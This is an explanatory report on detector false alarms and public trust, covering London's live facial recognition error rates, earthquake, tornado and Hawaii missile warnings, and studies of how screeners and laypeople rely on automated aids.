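The police first compile a watchlist of photographs. As people walk past the cameras, software turns each face into numerical values and compares them with the values for everyone on the list, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026), a barristers' bulletin. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system alerts officers when a score reaches the match threshold. If there is no match, the system deletes the biometric data immediately.

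Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but lets more people on the watchlist pass unnoticed. The score measures how alike two images are, so a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that they show the same person. That chance also depends on how many people on the watchlist are in the crowd and on the length of the list, since a longer list gives each passer-by more chances to resemble someone on it.

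When an alert appears, an officer compares the camera image with the watchlist photograph and decides whether they show the same person. If the match seems credible, nearby officers stop the person and check their identity, usually with a document or a fingerprint. The law generally forbids the police from relying on the software's output alone to make a decision that significantly affects someone.

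### The London trials

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six tests, in Stratford, Soho and Romford, for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). They watched officers in the control room and on the street. The match threshold was 0.55, as the manufacturer recommended.

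The system raised 46 alerts. The researchers excluded three that came before the street teams were ready and one for a man it had already matched that day.

| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Included in the analysis | 42 |
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person | 26 |
| Person disappeared into the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and checked their identity | 22 |
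| Wrong person | 14 |
| Right person | 8 |

Eight of 42 is 19%, which led to headlines such as ABC News's "Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police were innocent" (Davies, 2019). Fussey and Murray were more careful, because nobody had checked the identities of the 16 people whose matches officers rejected or the four who disappeared. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that were correct, was therefore between 19% and 67%. It was probably near the lower end, since some of the rejected matches paired people of different sexes or ethnicities.

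A correct match also did not always mean that the police still wanted the person. One man had already been through the courts but was still on the out-of-date watchlist. The system matched another person wrongly, but that person turned out to be wanted for something else, and officers made an arrest.

The researchers list the similarity scores for the Soho and Romford alerts. All nine people whom officers wrongly stopped there had scores of 0.60 or less, while six of the eight correct matches scored 0.61 or more. A threshold of 0.61 would therefore have prevented all nine wrong stops but missed two people on the watchlist. However, this threshold is chosen in hindsight from only a few alerts, and it might not have worked as well on another day.

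### Did officers defer to the system?

At Stratford, officers accepted all five alerts they could act on, sometimes immediately, and all five were wrong. Officers did not reject a match until midway through the third observed deployment. Their briefings stressed that an alert was never enough to establish someone's identity, but one briefing also described the technology as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

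Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Control-room officers sometimes radioed a description to the street team while still discussing the match, and every time, the team tried to stop the person. When the control-room officers disagreed, the policy was to intervene.

At Romford, street officers also received alerts on handheld devices, partly as a second check. Officers carrying the devices never refused a stop the control room requested, but they often stopped people whose matches it had decided not to pursue. On the second day, they made the final decision at least five times and were right twice. In one of the other cases, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists to a side street. The control room later judged the match not credible.

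Deference to the software is only one possible explanation. Officers stood close to the cameras, so the control room had a few seconds to decide before the person walked past them, and its radios sometimes failed. Officers also became more sceptical with experience, rejecting 16 of the 37 alerts after Stratford. In at least one case they were too sceptical. The control room rejected a match, but the street team stopped the person and found that the match was correct.

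Officers were supposed to accept a match "on the balance of probability", meaning it was more likely right than wrong. If they had judged this well, more than half of the people they stopped would probably have been the right ones, but only eight of 22 were. This suggests that officers relied too much on the system, but it isn't conclusive, because even if every accepted match had a 50% chance of being correct, eight or fewer would be correct about one time in seven.

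The Metropolitan Police had an opportunity to respond to a draft of the study but did not. According to the technology news site Verdict, deputy assistant commissioner Duncan Ball criticised the study's "negative and unbalanced tone" after publication and said the force had a legal basis for the trials. The force also said the system made a mistake in only one in 1,000 cases. That figure is consistent with the finding that most of the matches officers checked were wrong, and it does not address the criticism that officers accepted matches too readily.

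### Two error rates for the same deployment

The two sides divided the errors by different totals. The police divided false alerts by the number of faces scanned, while the 81% figure is the number of alerts that officers did not confirm as correct, divided by all alerts. The police figure approximates the false alarm rate, since almost no one who walks past is on the watchlist. The 81% figure is the share of alerts that are wrong, or 100% minus the PPV.

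Recent data show that the two can be far apart. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the results of each deployment, all of which used a threshold of 0.64. The table shows one day in Cricklewood, north-west London, and the total for the 295 deployments up to 16 October.

| | Cricklewood, 3 August | All deployments to 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned (estimate) | 3,500 | 4.65 million |
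| Alerts | 6 | 2,878 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 1 | 17 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.03% (1 in 3,500) | 0.0004% (1 in 270,000) |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 17% (1 in 6) | 0.6% (1 in 170) |

The Cricklewood figures are unusually poor and come from only six alerts, but they show that "one false alert in 3,500 faces" and "one in six alerts was wrong" can both be true of the same afternoon. A passer-by needs the first figure to judge the risk of a false alert, while an officer needs the second to decide whether to believe an alert.

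In the 2026 data, about one face in 1,600 triggered a correct alert. National policing requirements set a limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces. At that rate, the system would have raised about 4,650 false alerts and 2,860 correct ones, so 62% of alerts would have been wrong. A system can therefore meet the requirement even if most of its alerts are wrong.

In 2026, 0.6% of alerts from the Metropolitan Police's system were wrong, compared with at least a third in the trials, even though watchlists have grown from about 2,000 people to about 18,000. The threshold for an alert is higher now, but scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the threshold and how much from better software.

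In the 2026 figures, about 50 of the alerts that the force counts as true are unconfirmed, and a few rows do not add up. Even if all 50 were false, only about 2.3% of alerts would be wrong. More seriously, the data cannot show how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert, so measuring the hit rate requires a test in which known volunteers walk past the cameras.

#### What officers do with rare mistakes

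Officers now have good reason to trust an alert but little practice at rejecting one. In the year to September 2025, the system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers spoke briefly to six of them and did not stop the other four, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. None of the false alerts led to an arrest. Ten cases are too few to show how carefully officers check matches, and an officer who did not stop someone may not have rejected the match.

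In February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of a case he later brought. An officer would find this mistake hard to spot from the images because, as with the image at Kenwood, the resemblance that triggered the alert also made it seem credible to a person. In such cases, officers need evidence other than the face and need to take seriously the possibility that the person is telling the truth.

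### Tests across demographic groups

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on the ethnic mix of the people scanned. If half of the faces scanned belonged to Black people, and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten people falsely flagged would be Black about one time in 18. At 40%, this would happen about one time in 80. The force's list of deployments does not give the ethnicity of the people scanned.

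The makeup of the watchlist could also raise the false alarm rate for Black people in the street, even if the software compares any two faces equally well. If Black people make up a large share of the list, a Black passer-by may have more chances to resemble someone on it.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in 2022. About 400 volunteers walked past cameras, and the researchers also loaded 178,000 images into the system. The Metropolitan Police cites the test to support its claim that it uses the technology without bias. Fussey disagrees, according to Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*, a summary of a news report. At a threshold of 0.6, the system wrongly flagged seven people, all from ethnic minorities.

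A higher threshold reduces the number of people wrongly flagged in every group, but it also leaves fewer errors to compare. A test that produces only one or two false alerts will find no significant difference between groups, whether or not one exists.

#### Essex Police's pause

Essex Police had its own software tested by the University of Cambridge and the NPL. The force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that neither study found disproportionate false identifications. Both found that the software was better at recognising Black men on the watchlist than people in any other group, but the difference was statistically significant only in the Cambridge study. The force paused its deployments when it received the Cambridge results and waited for the NPL's.

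This difference in hit rates means that a wanted Black man who walks past the cameras is more likely to trigger an alert than a wanted white man. It could make police enforcement unequal, but it does not put innocent people at greater risk of a false alert.

The force decided that a threshold of 55 was fair, because the NPL had found no significant differences between groups at 55, 60 or 65. The threshold of 55 is not comparable with the Metropolitan Police's 0.64, since the two forces use different software. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against going above 55 because the system would then miss a larger number of dangerous offenders. Taylor also considered 51, but thought that finding 1.7% more people might not justify increasing "the proportion of false alarms by .23%".

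It is unclear whether the 0.23% is a share of all faces scanned, which would add 46 false alerts in a crowd of 20,000, or a relative increase in the existing number of false alerts, which would add almost none. Publishing a threshold helps the public little if the accompanying error figures are this ambiguous.

### The High Court ruling and the planned law

Fussey and Murray thought a court might well find the London trials unlawful, partly because no law explicitly authorised them and the watchlist criteria were vague. In 2020 the Court of Appeal criticised South Wales Police for similar reasons in a case brought by Edward Bridges. It found no clear criteria for whom the police could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras.

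Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy, arguing that it left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the technology. On 21 April 2026 the High Court ruled the policy lawful. The policy allows deployments only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, or when specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

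The ruling provides no evidence about how accurate the system is. The judges said they were not assessing the system's merits as a policing tool, and they refused to admit expert reports on matters such as its effectiveness. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a claim under the public sector equality duty.

The government wants a more specific legal framework as police expand their use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a law requiring deployments to be proportionate and based on intelligence. It also proposes independent testing for bias, a code of practice, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. According to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), from the surveillance newsletter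 Crow's Nest, the government is paying to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales, and the Metropolitan Police plans to install permanent cameras on Oxford Street in London in December 2026.

Officials often cite arrests as evidence that the technology works. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. A trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 more arrests over six months, and crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests show that the system finds wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that it works, because crime may also have fallen in places without cameras.

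A correct match does not always lead to an arrest, because watchlists can include people the police only want to check. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. Someone who objects to police stopping the other 79 will not change their mind if they learn that the system identified all of them correctly.

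### Public acceptance and published figures

Fussey and Murray describe a survey of 1,092 Londoners by the independent London Police Ethics Panel. The panel published the results in May 2019, after the trials had ended. In the survey, 57% of respondents thought police use of live facial recognition was acceptable.

| Age | Considered police use acceptable |
|---|---|
| 16–24 | 45% |
| 25–39 | 48% |
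| 40–54 | 62% |
| 55 and over | 66% |

Answers also varied with the purpose for which the police would use the technology. The question measures acceptance, which can differ from belief in the system's accuracy. A person may think the software makes mistakes but accept it because an officer checks each match, or believe it is almost always right but object to the police scanning millions of faces. Big Brother Watch (2025) responded to the Metropolitan Police's annual figures by calling it "alarming" that the cameras had scanned more than three million people in a year, an objection that a lower error rate does not address.

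The Home Office published a newer national survey in December 2025, alongside its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. In the consultation, the responsible minister called the findings encouraging and said there were signs of public support if police used the technology "with the necessary safeguards". The minister's statement describes conditional acceptance, but it does not show how accurate people think the system is or whether they had seen any performance figures.

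The government also says responses to the consultation showed strong support for the technology and a need for stronger safeguards. But people choose whether to respond, so respondents' views may differ from those of the wider public.

None of this evidence shows that publishing thresholds or error figures has changed people's belief in the system's accuracy or their acceptance of its use. Repeating the 2019 question today could show whether acceptance has risen, but not why, because the number of deployments, the arrests and the news coverage have changed along with the error rate. In Ventura's skin-mark experiment, telling people about an AI's limitations in advance did not reliably change their general trust in it, but a low error rate might affect people differently from a warning.

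A direct test would randomly assign people to see the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are wrong, both figures or neither. Researchers would then ask people how often they thought the system was wrong and, separately, whether they accepted its use. The test should include enough young people and Black Londoners to compare groups, since average acceptance could rise even as it fell among the people most worried about the technology.

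The force could also make its figures easier to use. Its 2026 list gives the number of false alerts at each deployment, but it calculates the false alert rate only as a percentage of faces scanned, so readers have to work out for themselves what share of alerts were wrong. The percentages are also sometimes incorrect. For a deployment in Uxbridge on 1 October, the list gives one false alert among 12,308 faces as 0.00008%, when the correct figure is about 0.008%, a hundred times higher.

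The list also combines the outcomes of true and false alerts, so it does not show how many people officers stopped because of a false alert. Adding that number would let the public judge how well officers check the system's matches, as well as how often the software is wrong.

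## Earthquake, tornado and missile warnings sent to the public

Warnings of earthquakes, tornadoes and missiles go straight to the public, who may have only seconds to decide what to do, whereas a police officer who gets a facial recognition alert can check it before acting. Officials worry that false alarms will make people ignore the next warning, much as airport screeners ignored many correct alarms from explosives detectors.

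Of the warnings discussed here, only the earthquake alerts are automatic. ShakeAlert, run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), and Google's Android Earthquake Alerts both send warnings without human approval. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service decide whether to issue a tornado warning, using radar, reports from the ground and their own judgement. In Hawaii in 2018, an employee sent a false missile alert by hand. Most of the evidence about public reactions comes from tornado warnings and the Hawaii alert, and people might judge a machine's mistakes differently from a person's.

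### From the first tremor to a phone alert

Earthquake early warning systems detect an earthquake after it begins and can alert people before the shaking reaches them, because phone and internet signals travel faster than seismic waves (Harvard University, 2026). The first waves are fast and usually weak, and the slower ones behind them do most of the damage. Sensors near the source pick up the first waves and send their readings to a processing centre. Software there compares the readings, estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, and alerts phones in the area likely to shake.

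More data would improve the estimate, but waiting for it uses up the warning time. On 9 December 2024 a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 63 km east of Carson City, Nevada. ShakeAlert issued its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, with the right magnitude and a location about 5 km off. Its last update, at 36.5 seconds, halved the location error. If the damaging waves travelled at about 3.5 km a second, they reached Carson City after 18 seconds, less than two seconds after the first message and about 18 seconds before the last update.

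Many countries that have earthquakes lack a network of seismometers, so Google uses the motion sensors in Android phones. Movement in a single phone is poor evidence of an earthquake because phones also move when people pick them up, but software can look for many phones in the same area shaking at once. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and delivered alerts in 98 countries. By March 2024 it had issued 1,279 alerts, of which three were false, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*. Thunderstorms set off two of the false alerts, and a mass notification that made phones vibrate set off the third.

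That is a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 99.8%, but an alert counts as correct if an earthquake happened, even if the person who received it felt nothing. Of the users who gave feedback, 36% received the alert before the shaking started, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. The rest presumably felt no shaking, so the alert may have seemed false to them.

Google's system also performed well in a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Türkiye in 2025, detecting it after 5.31 seconds and alerting more than 16 million users with 99% precision (PPV). *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a median warning of 56 seconds for weak shaking, but less near the source, where people needed it most. Estimating magnitude remains difficult. If the software underestimates a large earthquake, it will warn too small an area, and a count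 of false alerts will not include the people it missed.

### The Nevada earthquake that did not happen

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a warning for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. Reuters reported that phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, received alerts with instructions to drop, cover and hold on. A USGS geophysicist told Reuters that the system had previously got magnitudes or depths wrong, but the geophysicist knew of no earlier false alert like this one.

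USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to five seismometers. A communications fault produced false readings from three, a fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth picked up local noise in an urban area. The software's safeguards failed to stop the alert.

Agreement between stations is strong evidence only if they fail independently. Suppose each of five stations has a 1% chance of giving a false reading at a given moment. The chance that all five do so at once is one in 10 billion if their errors are independent, but one in a million if a single fault can affect three of them. USGS is changing how the software handles false readings but keeping the requirement for extremely rapid alerts.

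The USGS cancelled the alert several minutes after issuing it, according to *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* (Fang, 2025). California lawmakers demanded an explanation. No published study appears to have measured how people reacted or whether they now trust ShakeAlert less.

### Do false tornado warnings cost lives?

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. Meteorologists call this share the false alarm ratio, which is 100% minus the PPV and is not the same as the false alarm rate.

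*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used a statistical model to compare US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes in areas with a false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. Repeated false alarms may have led people to ignore warnings (a cry-wolf effect), but casualty records do not show whether they did. Places with more false alarms may also differ in ways the model did not capture, such as how easily residents can see a tornado coming.

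For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by phone about what they had done during one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. The interviews took place within about a month of each event. In counties with higher false alarm ratios, people were less likely to have taken any protective action, especially sheltering. But people's own ratings of how often false alarms occurred in their area did not predict what they did, and 65% gave a rating of only 1 or 2 out of 10.

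The evidence for the link with sheltering is weaker than it looks from 804 interviews, because they cover only 17 events and so give at most 17 county ratios to compare. The researchers counted the year of the event in each county's ratio. Two of the events were false alarms, which raised the ratio in those counties and left residents with no tornado to shelter from. This could produce part of the link even if residents lost no trust in warnings. Only 11% of the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

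For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed about 4,000 adults online in 12 southeastern states. They found, by contrast, that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a past tornado warning. People who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 8% for every 10 points on a 100-point scale. Acting on warnings may itself raise people's estimates, since someone who has often sheltered from tornadoes that never came has more false alarms to remember.

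The survey by Lim and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that residents think warnings are more accurate than they are, because it asked how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. Respondents put the frequency at 39 out of 100 on average, while about 87% of warnings in their counties were false. The average county had about 12.6 warnings in five years, or roughly two false alarms a year, so someone could know that most warnings are false and still reasonably call false alarms infrequent.

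#### Why the results differ

Based on published estimates, the table compares how the odds of taking protective action changed in the two sets of interviews and surveys when the actual false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher.

| Data | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | 18% lower | 29% lower to 6% lower |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | 6% higher | 3% lower to 15% higher |
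| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | 3% higher | 6% lower to 13% higher |

The first interval does not overlap the second and barely overlaps the third, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences. But the first interval should probably be wider, because people interviewed after the same event had the same county ratio and faced the same storm.

Both results could also be correct, because the studies covered different times and places. The phone interviews took place before phone alerts and social media were widespread, and covered counties from Colorado to New York. In the southeastern surveys, about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, and few lived where most warnings had been right. If people stop adjusting their behaviour once nearly all warnings are false, surveys in such a region would find little effect.

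Delay could explain why the southeastern surveys and the casualty figures seem to disagree. After a false alarm, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 55% also said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. Someone who checks for five minutes before sheltering can truthfully report having taken action, but may not survive the delay. Lim and colleagues cite research on the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, which found that residents used to frequent false alarms did not respond in time.

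The disagreement matters because, unless detection methods improve, forecasters can reduce false alarms only by missing more tornadoes or warning people later. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to warn when in doubt. Simmons and Sutter estimate that false alarms and lead times affect casualties about equally, so neither more nor fewer warnings would save lives overall. Forecasters have moved towards fewer warnings. Since 2012, the false alarm ratio, lead times and the share of tornadoes detected have all fallen.

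Trainor and colleagues report that research on other hazards, including hurricanes and floods, has mostly found no cry-wolf effect. A plausible reading of the tornado evidence is that false alarms make some people slower or less likely to shelter, without making the public ignore warnings altogether. The size of that effect is uncertain.

### Hawaii's 38 minutes

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a warning of an incoming ballistic missile on their phones, televisions and radios. It added, "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." No detector had raised an alarm. The state's emergency management agency was running a drill without telling its warning officers in advance, and one of them thought the attack was real. The recording that started the drill included both the word "exercise" and the words "this is not a drill".

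*Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018) is testimony to senators on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which investigated the alert. The officer who sent the alert was the only person who believed the threat was real, so requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented it. The day supervisor was out of the room after a misunderstanding about which shift would run the drill.

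Agency officials received Hawaii's false missile alert on their own phones at 8:10 and started to cancel it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018). But the drill checklist had no procedure for telling the public that an alert was false. Government Technology's *Researchers to Use Hawaii Missile Alert Scare to Survey Social Media Trust* reports that Congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard tweeted a correction at 8:19 and the agency followed a minute later. People who relied on the channels that had carried the alert didn't receive a correction until 8:45.

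#### What people did

McGinnis described widespread panic. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, surveyed people and found that many had looked for more information and watched how others reacted. Harlow, in *Study Highlights Residents Reactions to False Missile Alert*, reported that most respondents did not panic and that a majority checked social media or asked family and friends. Some were fatalistic, and some had lingering symptoms of traumatic stress.

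About 16% of survey respondents saw Gabbard's tweet and passed it on, according to BBC Science Focus' *Missile threat?*. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and email, so the survey probably overstates how many people in Hawaii heard the early corrections.

People who look for confirmation of an alert do not necessarily trust it too little, because they can check their phones while sheltering. Checking becomes dangerous when it delays sheltering. Some people did not know what to do even if they believed the alert. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) quotes one person who ran around a hotel room wondering how to shelter from a missile.

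#### Trust after the correction

Murthy and colleagues analysed 14,530 tweets from the 38 minutes before and the 38 minutes after the correction. Before the correction, people shared the alert, tried to verify it and expressed fear. Mistrust of the authorities appeared as a theme only afterwards, along with anger about the delay. The researchers do not report how many tweets expressed mistrust, and their search terms did not limit the results to people in Hawaii.

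Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, analysed more than a million tweets from people who probably lived in Hawaii and found that many stayed anxious for days after the false missile alert was corrected, according to UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*. This does not show that they distrusted alerts, since a person who is still anxious may react faster to the next one.

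DeYoung's respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning, according to University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. This suggests that the false alert did not destroy trust in every kind of warning. Without a survey from before the alert, we cannot tell how much of the difference the false alert caused. People in Hawaii may always have found tsunami warnings more believable because tsunamis have struck the islands before. These studies also recorded intentions and feelings, so they could not show what people would do if another missile alert came.

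### Corrections, explanations and graded warnings

The FCC recommends correcting a false alert over the same systems that carried it. This is worth doing even if it has no effect on trust, because it stops people from sheltering and fearing for their lives without cause. The angry tweets about Hawaii's delay suggest that speed also matters for trust, but no study has compared otherwise similar false alerts with fast and slow corrections. Hawaii also began requiring two people to approve each alert, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). ShakeAlert cannot use that safeguard without losing the seconds that make its warnings useful, and even a correction one minute later would come after most people had reacted.

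Explaining false alarms might help people tell a reasonable warning from a mistake. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described an event that did not develop as predicted, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and some of them thought officials had lied. The public had no regular way to learn which kind a false alarm was, because the National Weather Service did not announce that a tornado warning had been false or explain why.

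A short follow-up message could fill that gap, but there is little evidence that it would change behaviour, since how people defined false alarms did not predict whether they took protective action. An explanation can also reveal a real weakness. After reading that three stations failed together in Nevada, a person might reasonably trust ShakeAlert less until USGS has fixed the problem. The agency published its explanation 40 days after the alert, when many recipients had probably stopped following the story. Forecasters could test explanations by sending them after randomly chosen false tornado warnings and comparing how quickly people respond to the next warning.

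Graded warnings would show how likely the danger is. Like likelihood alarms for operators, they could separate strong evidence from weak, and a tornado warning that gave a 20% chance would not look like a mistake every time no tornado came. Lim and colleagues cite an argument by Roulston and Smith that a yes-or-no forecast rests on an unstated assumption about how many false alarms people will tolerate. A probability lets the people who bear the consequences decide how many false alarms to accept.

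Those consequences vary between households. Suppose being caught by a tornado without shelter is a loss of 1,000 units, going down to a cellar is a loss of 1, and leaving a mobile home to find shelter is a loss of 20. The response threshold is then about 0.1% for the family with a cellar and 2% for the family in the mobile home. At a 1% chance of a direct hit, the first family should shelter and the second should wait for stronger evidence, although the greater danger inside a mobile home would lower its threshold. Each family needs to compare its threshold with the chance of a tornado at its own address, which is much lower than a tornado warning's PPV, the chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area.

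For earthquakes, people would have to choose an alert threshold in advance, since nobody can weigh probabilities in the two seconds before the shaking starts. A San Francisco resident who had asked for alerts only about strong shaking might not have received the Nevada alert, but a Carson City resident with the same setting would have, because the software had mistaken bad data for a large earthquake nearby.

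American phone users can switch off most emergency alerts, but someone who does so after a false alarm will also miss real warnings. Phone companies or app developers could count how many users turn alerts off in the days after a false alarm, as a behavioral measure of lost trust.

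## Why operators and the public judge the same detector differently

Airport screeners and police officers have to keep working with a detector even if they stop trusting it, while a phone user who stops trusting earthquake alerts can switch them off. Operators therefore see far more of what a detector does. Members of the public mostly hear about it when it fails or when someone is selling it, and they encounter it directly only when it flags them.

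The live facial recognition system used by London's Metropolitan Police made so few confirmed mistakes in 2026 that an officer could work at many deployments without seeing one. But a newspaper reader may hear about several mistakes and very few of the correct matches, because wrongful stops are more newsworthy than routine identity checks.

People who are searched see an even less representative sample of a detector's results. If an explosives detector falsely flags 6% of harmless bags, a frequent flyer can expect a search about once in 17 trips. For someone who has never carried a bomb, every one of those alarms is false, however good the detector is.

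But screeners, too, see mostly false alarms and seldom learn what was in the bags they cleared, so experience of a detector's mistakes cannot fully explain why the two groups judge it differently. They also differ in how well they can do the task themselves, what they expect of machines, and how a mistake harms them.

### The same X-ray task for screeners and students

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), 30 professional screeners and 30 students looked for guns and knives in 265 greyscale X-ray images, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group had an automated aid, which they could switch off or set to frame either any suspicious bag or the suspicious object itself.

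The aid was right 75% of the time. It flagged every bag that contained a weapon, but sometimes marked the wrong object in those bags, and it also flagged some harmless bags. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners with aid | Students, no aid | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Weapons marked correctly | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
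| Alarms followed | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Silences accepted | – | 96% | – | 88% |
| Self-confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | – | 4.3 | – | 4.0 |

The aid helped the students but did not significantly change the screeners' sensitivity (d'). Even with the aid, the students did much worse than screeners without it. The screeners followed more of the aid's alarms than the students did and more often accepted its judgment when it raised no alarm, although the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers had expected the students to follow the aid more, since they had more to gain from it.

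Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners judged the aid's reliability better than students did, because screeners followed 76% of its alarms and it was right about 75% of the time. But a person can agree with an aid without being influenced by it. Based on the unaided groups' scores, and assuming that false alarms and wrongly placed frames were equally common, screeners would have reported a weapon in about 62% of the flagged images without the aid, and students in about 41%. The aid would then have raised agreement by about 14 percentage points among screeners and 17 among students. Most of the gap in agreement between the groups probably comes from skill, since people who can see the weapon will agree with an aid that points to it.

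The comparison also leaves out three of the 15 screeners in the aided group, who kept the aid switched off throughout. No student did this. The 76% therefore excludes the screeners least interested in the aid.

Students who said they trusted the aid more followed more of its alarms (r = 0.56), but there was no such link among the screeners (r = −0.06). These figures are rough, with only 12 screeners and 15 students, but the pattern makes sense. A screener can inspect the bag and decide whether an alarm is right, while a novice who sees only grey shapes has little to go on except a general opinion of the machine. Most of the public is in the novice's position, so public trust would depend more on reputation and less on the evidence behind a particular alarm.

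### Knowing about AI

Familiarity with the technology might also help explain why operators and the public judge a detector differently. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested.

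Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, over-reliance among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

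The curve shows only how often people switched, not whether they should have. Participants got just over half of their practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice from a well-tested system was sensible. They could not know that the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct. Someone who switches 16% of the time may have better judgement than someone who switches 25% of the time, or may just be more stubborn. Participants who did badly in practice provide better evidence of judgement. Among their switches that changed whether they were right, the share that corrected a wrong answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

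Background also explained very little of the variation in switching, and few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

The description of the system's testing substantially affected how often people with above-average trust in AI took the system's advice, but it had less effect on people with below-average trust. If the same holds for real detectors, published test results will mainly influence people who already trust the technology.

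#### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets receive military training and lessons in working with AI, though they are not yet operators.

On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public group agreed. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was, switching after 8.5% of recommendations from well-tested advisers and 4.6% from those still in testing. The public group switched almost equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

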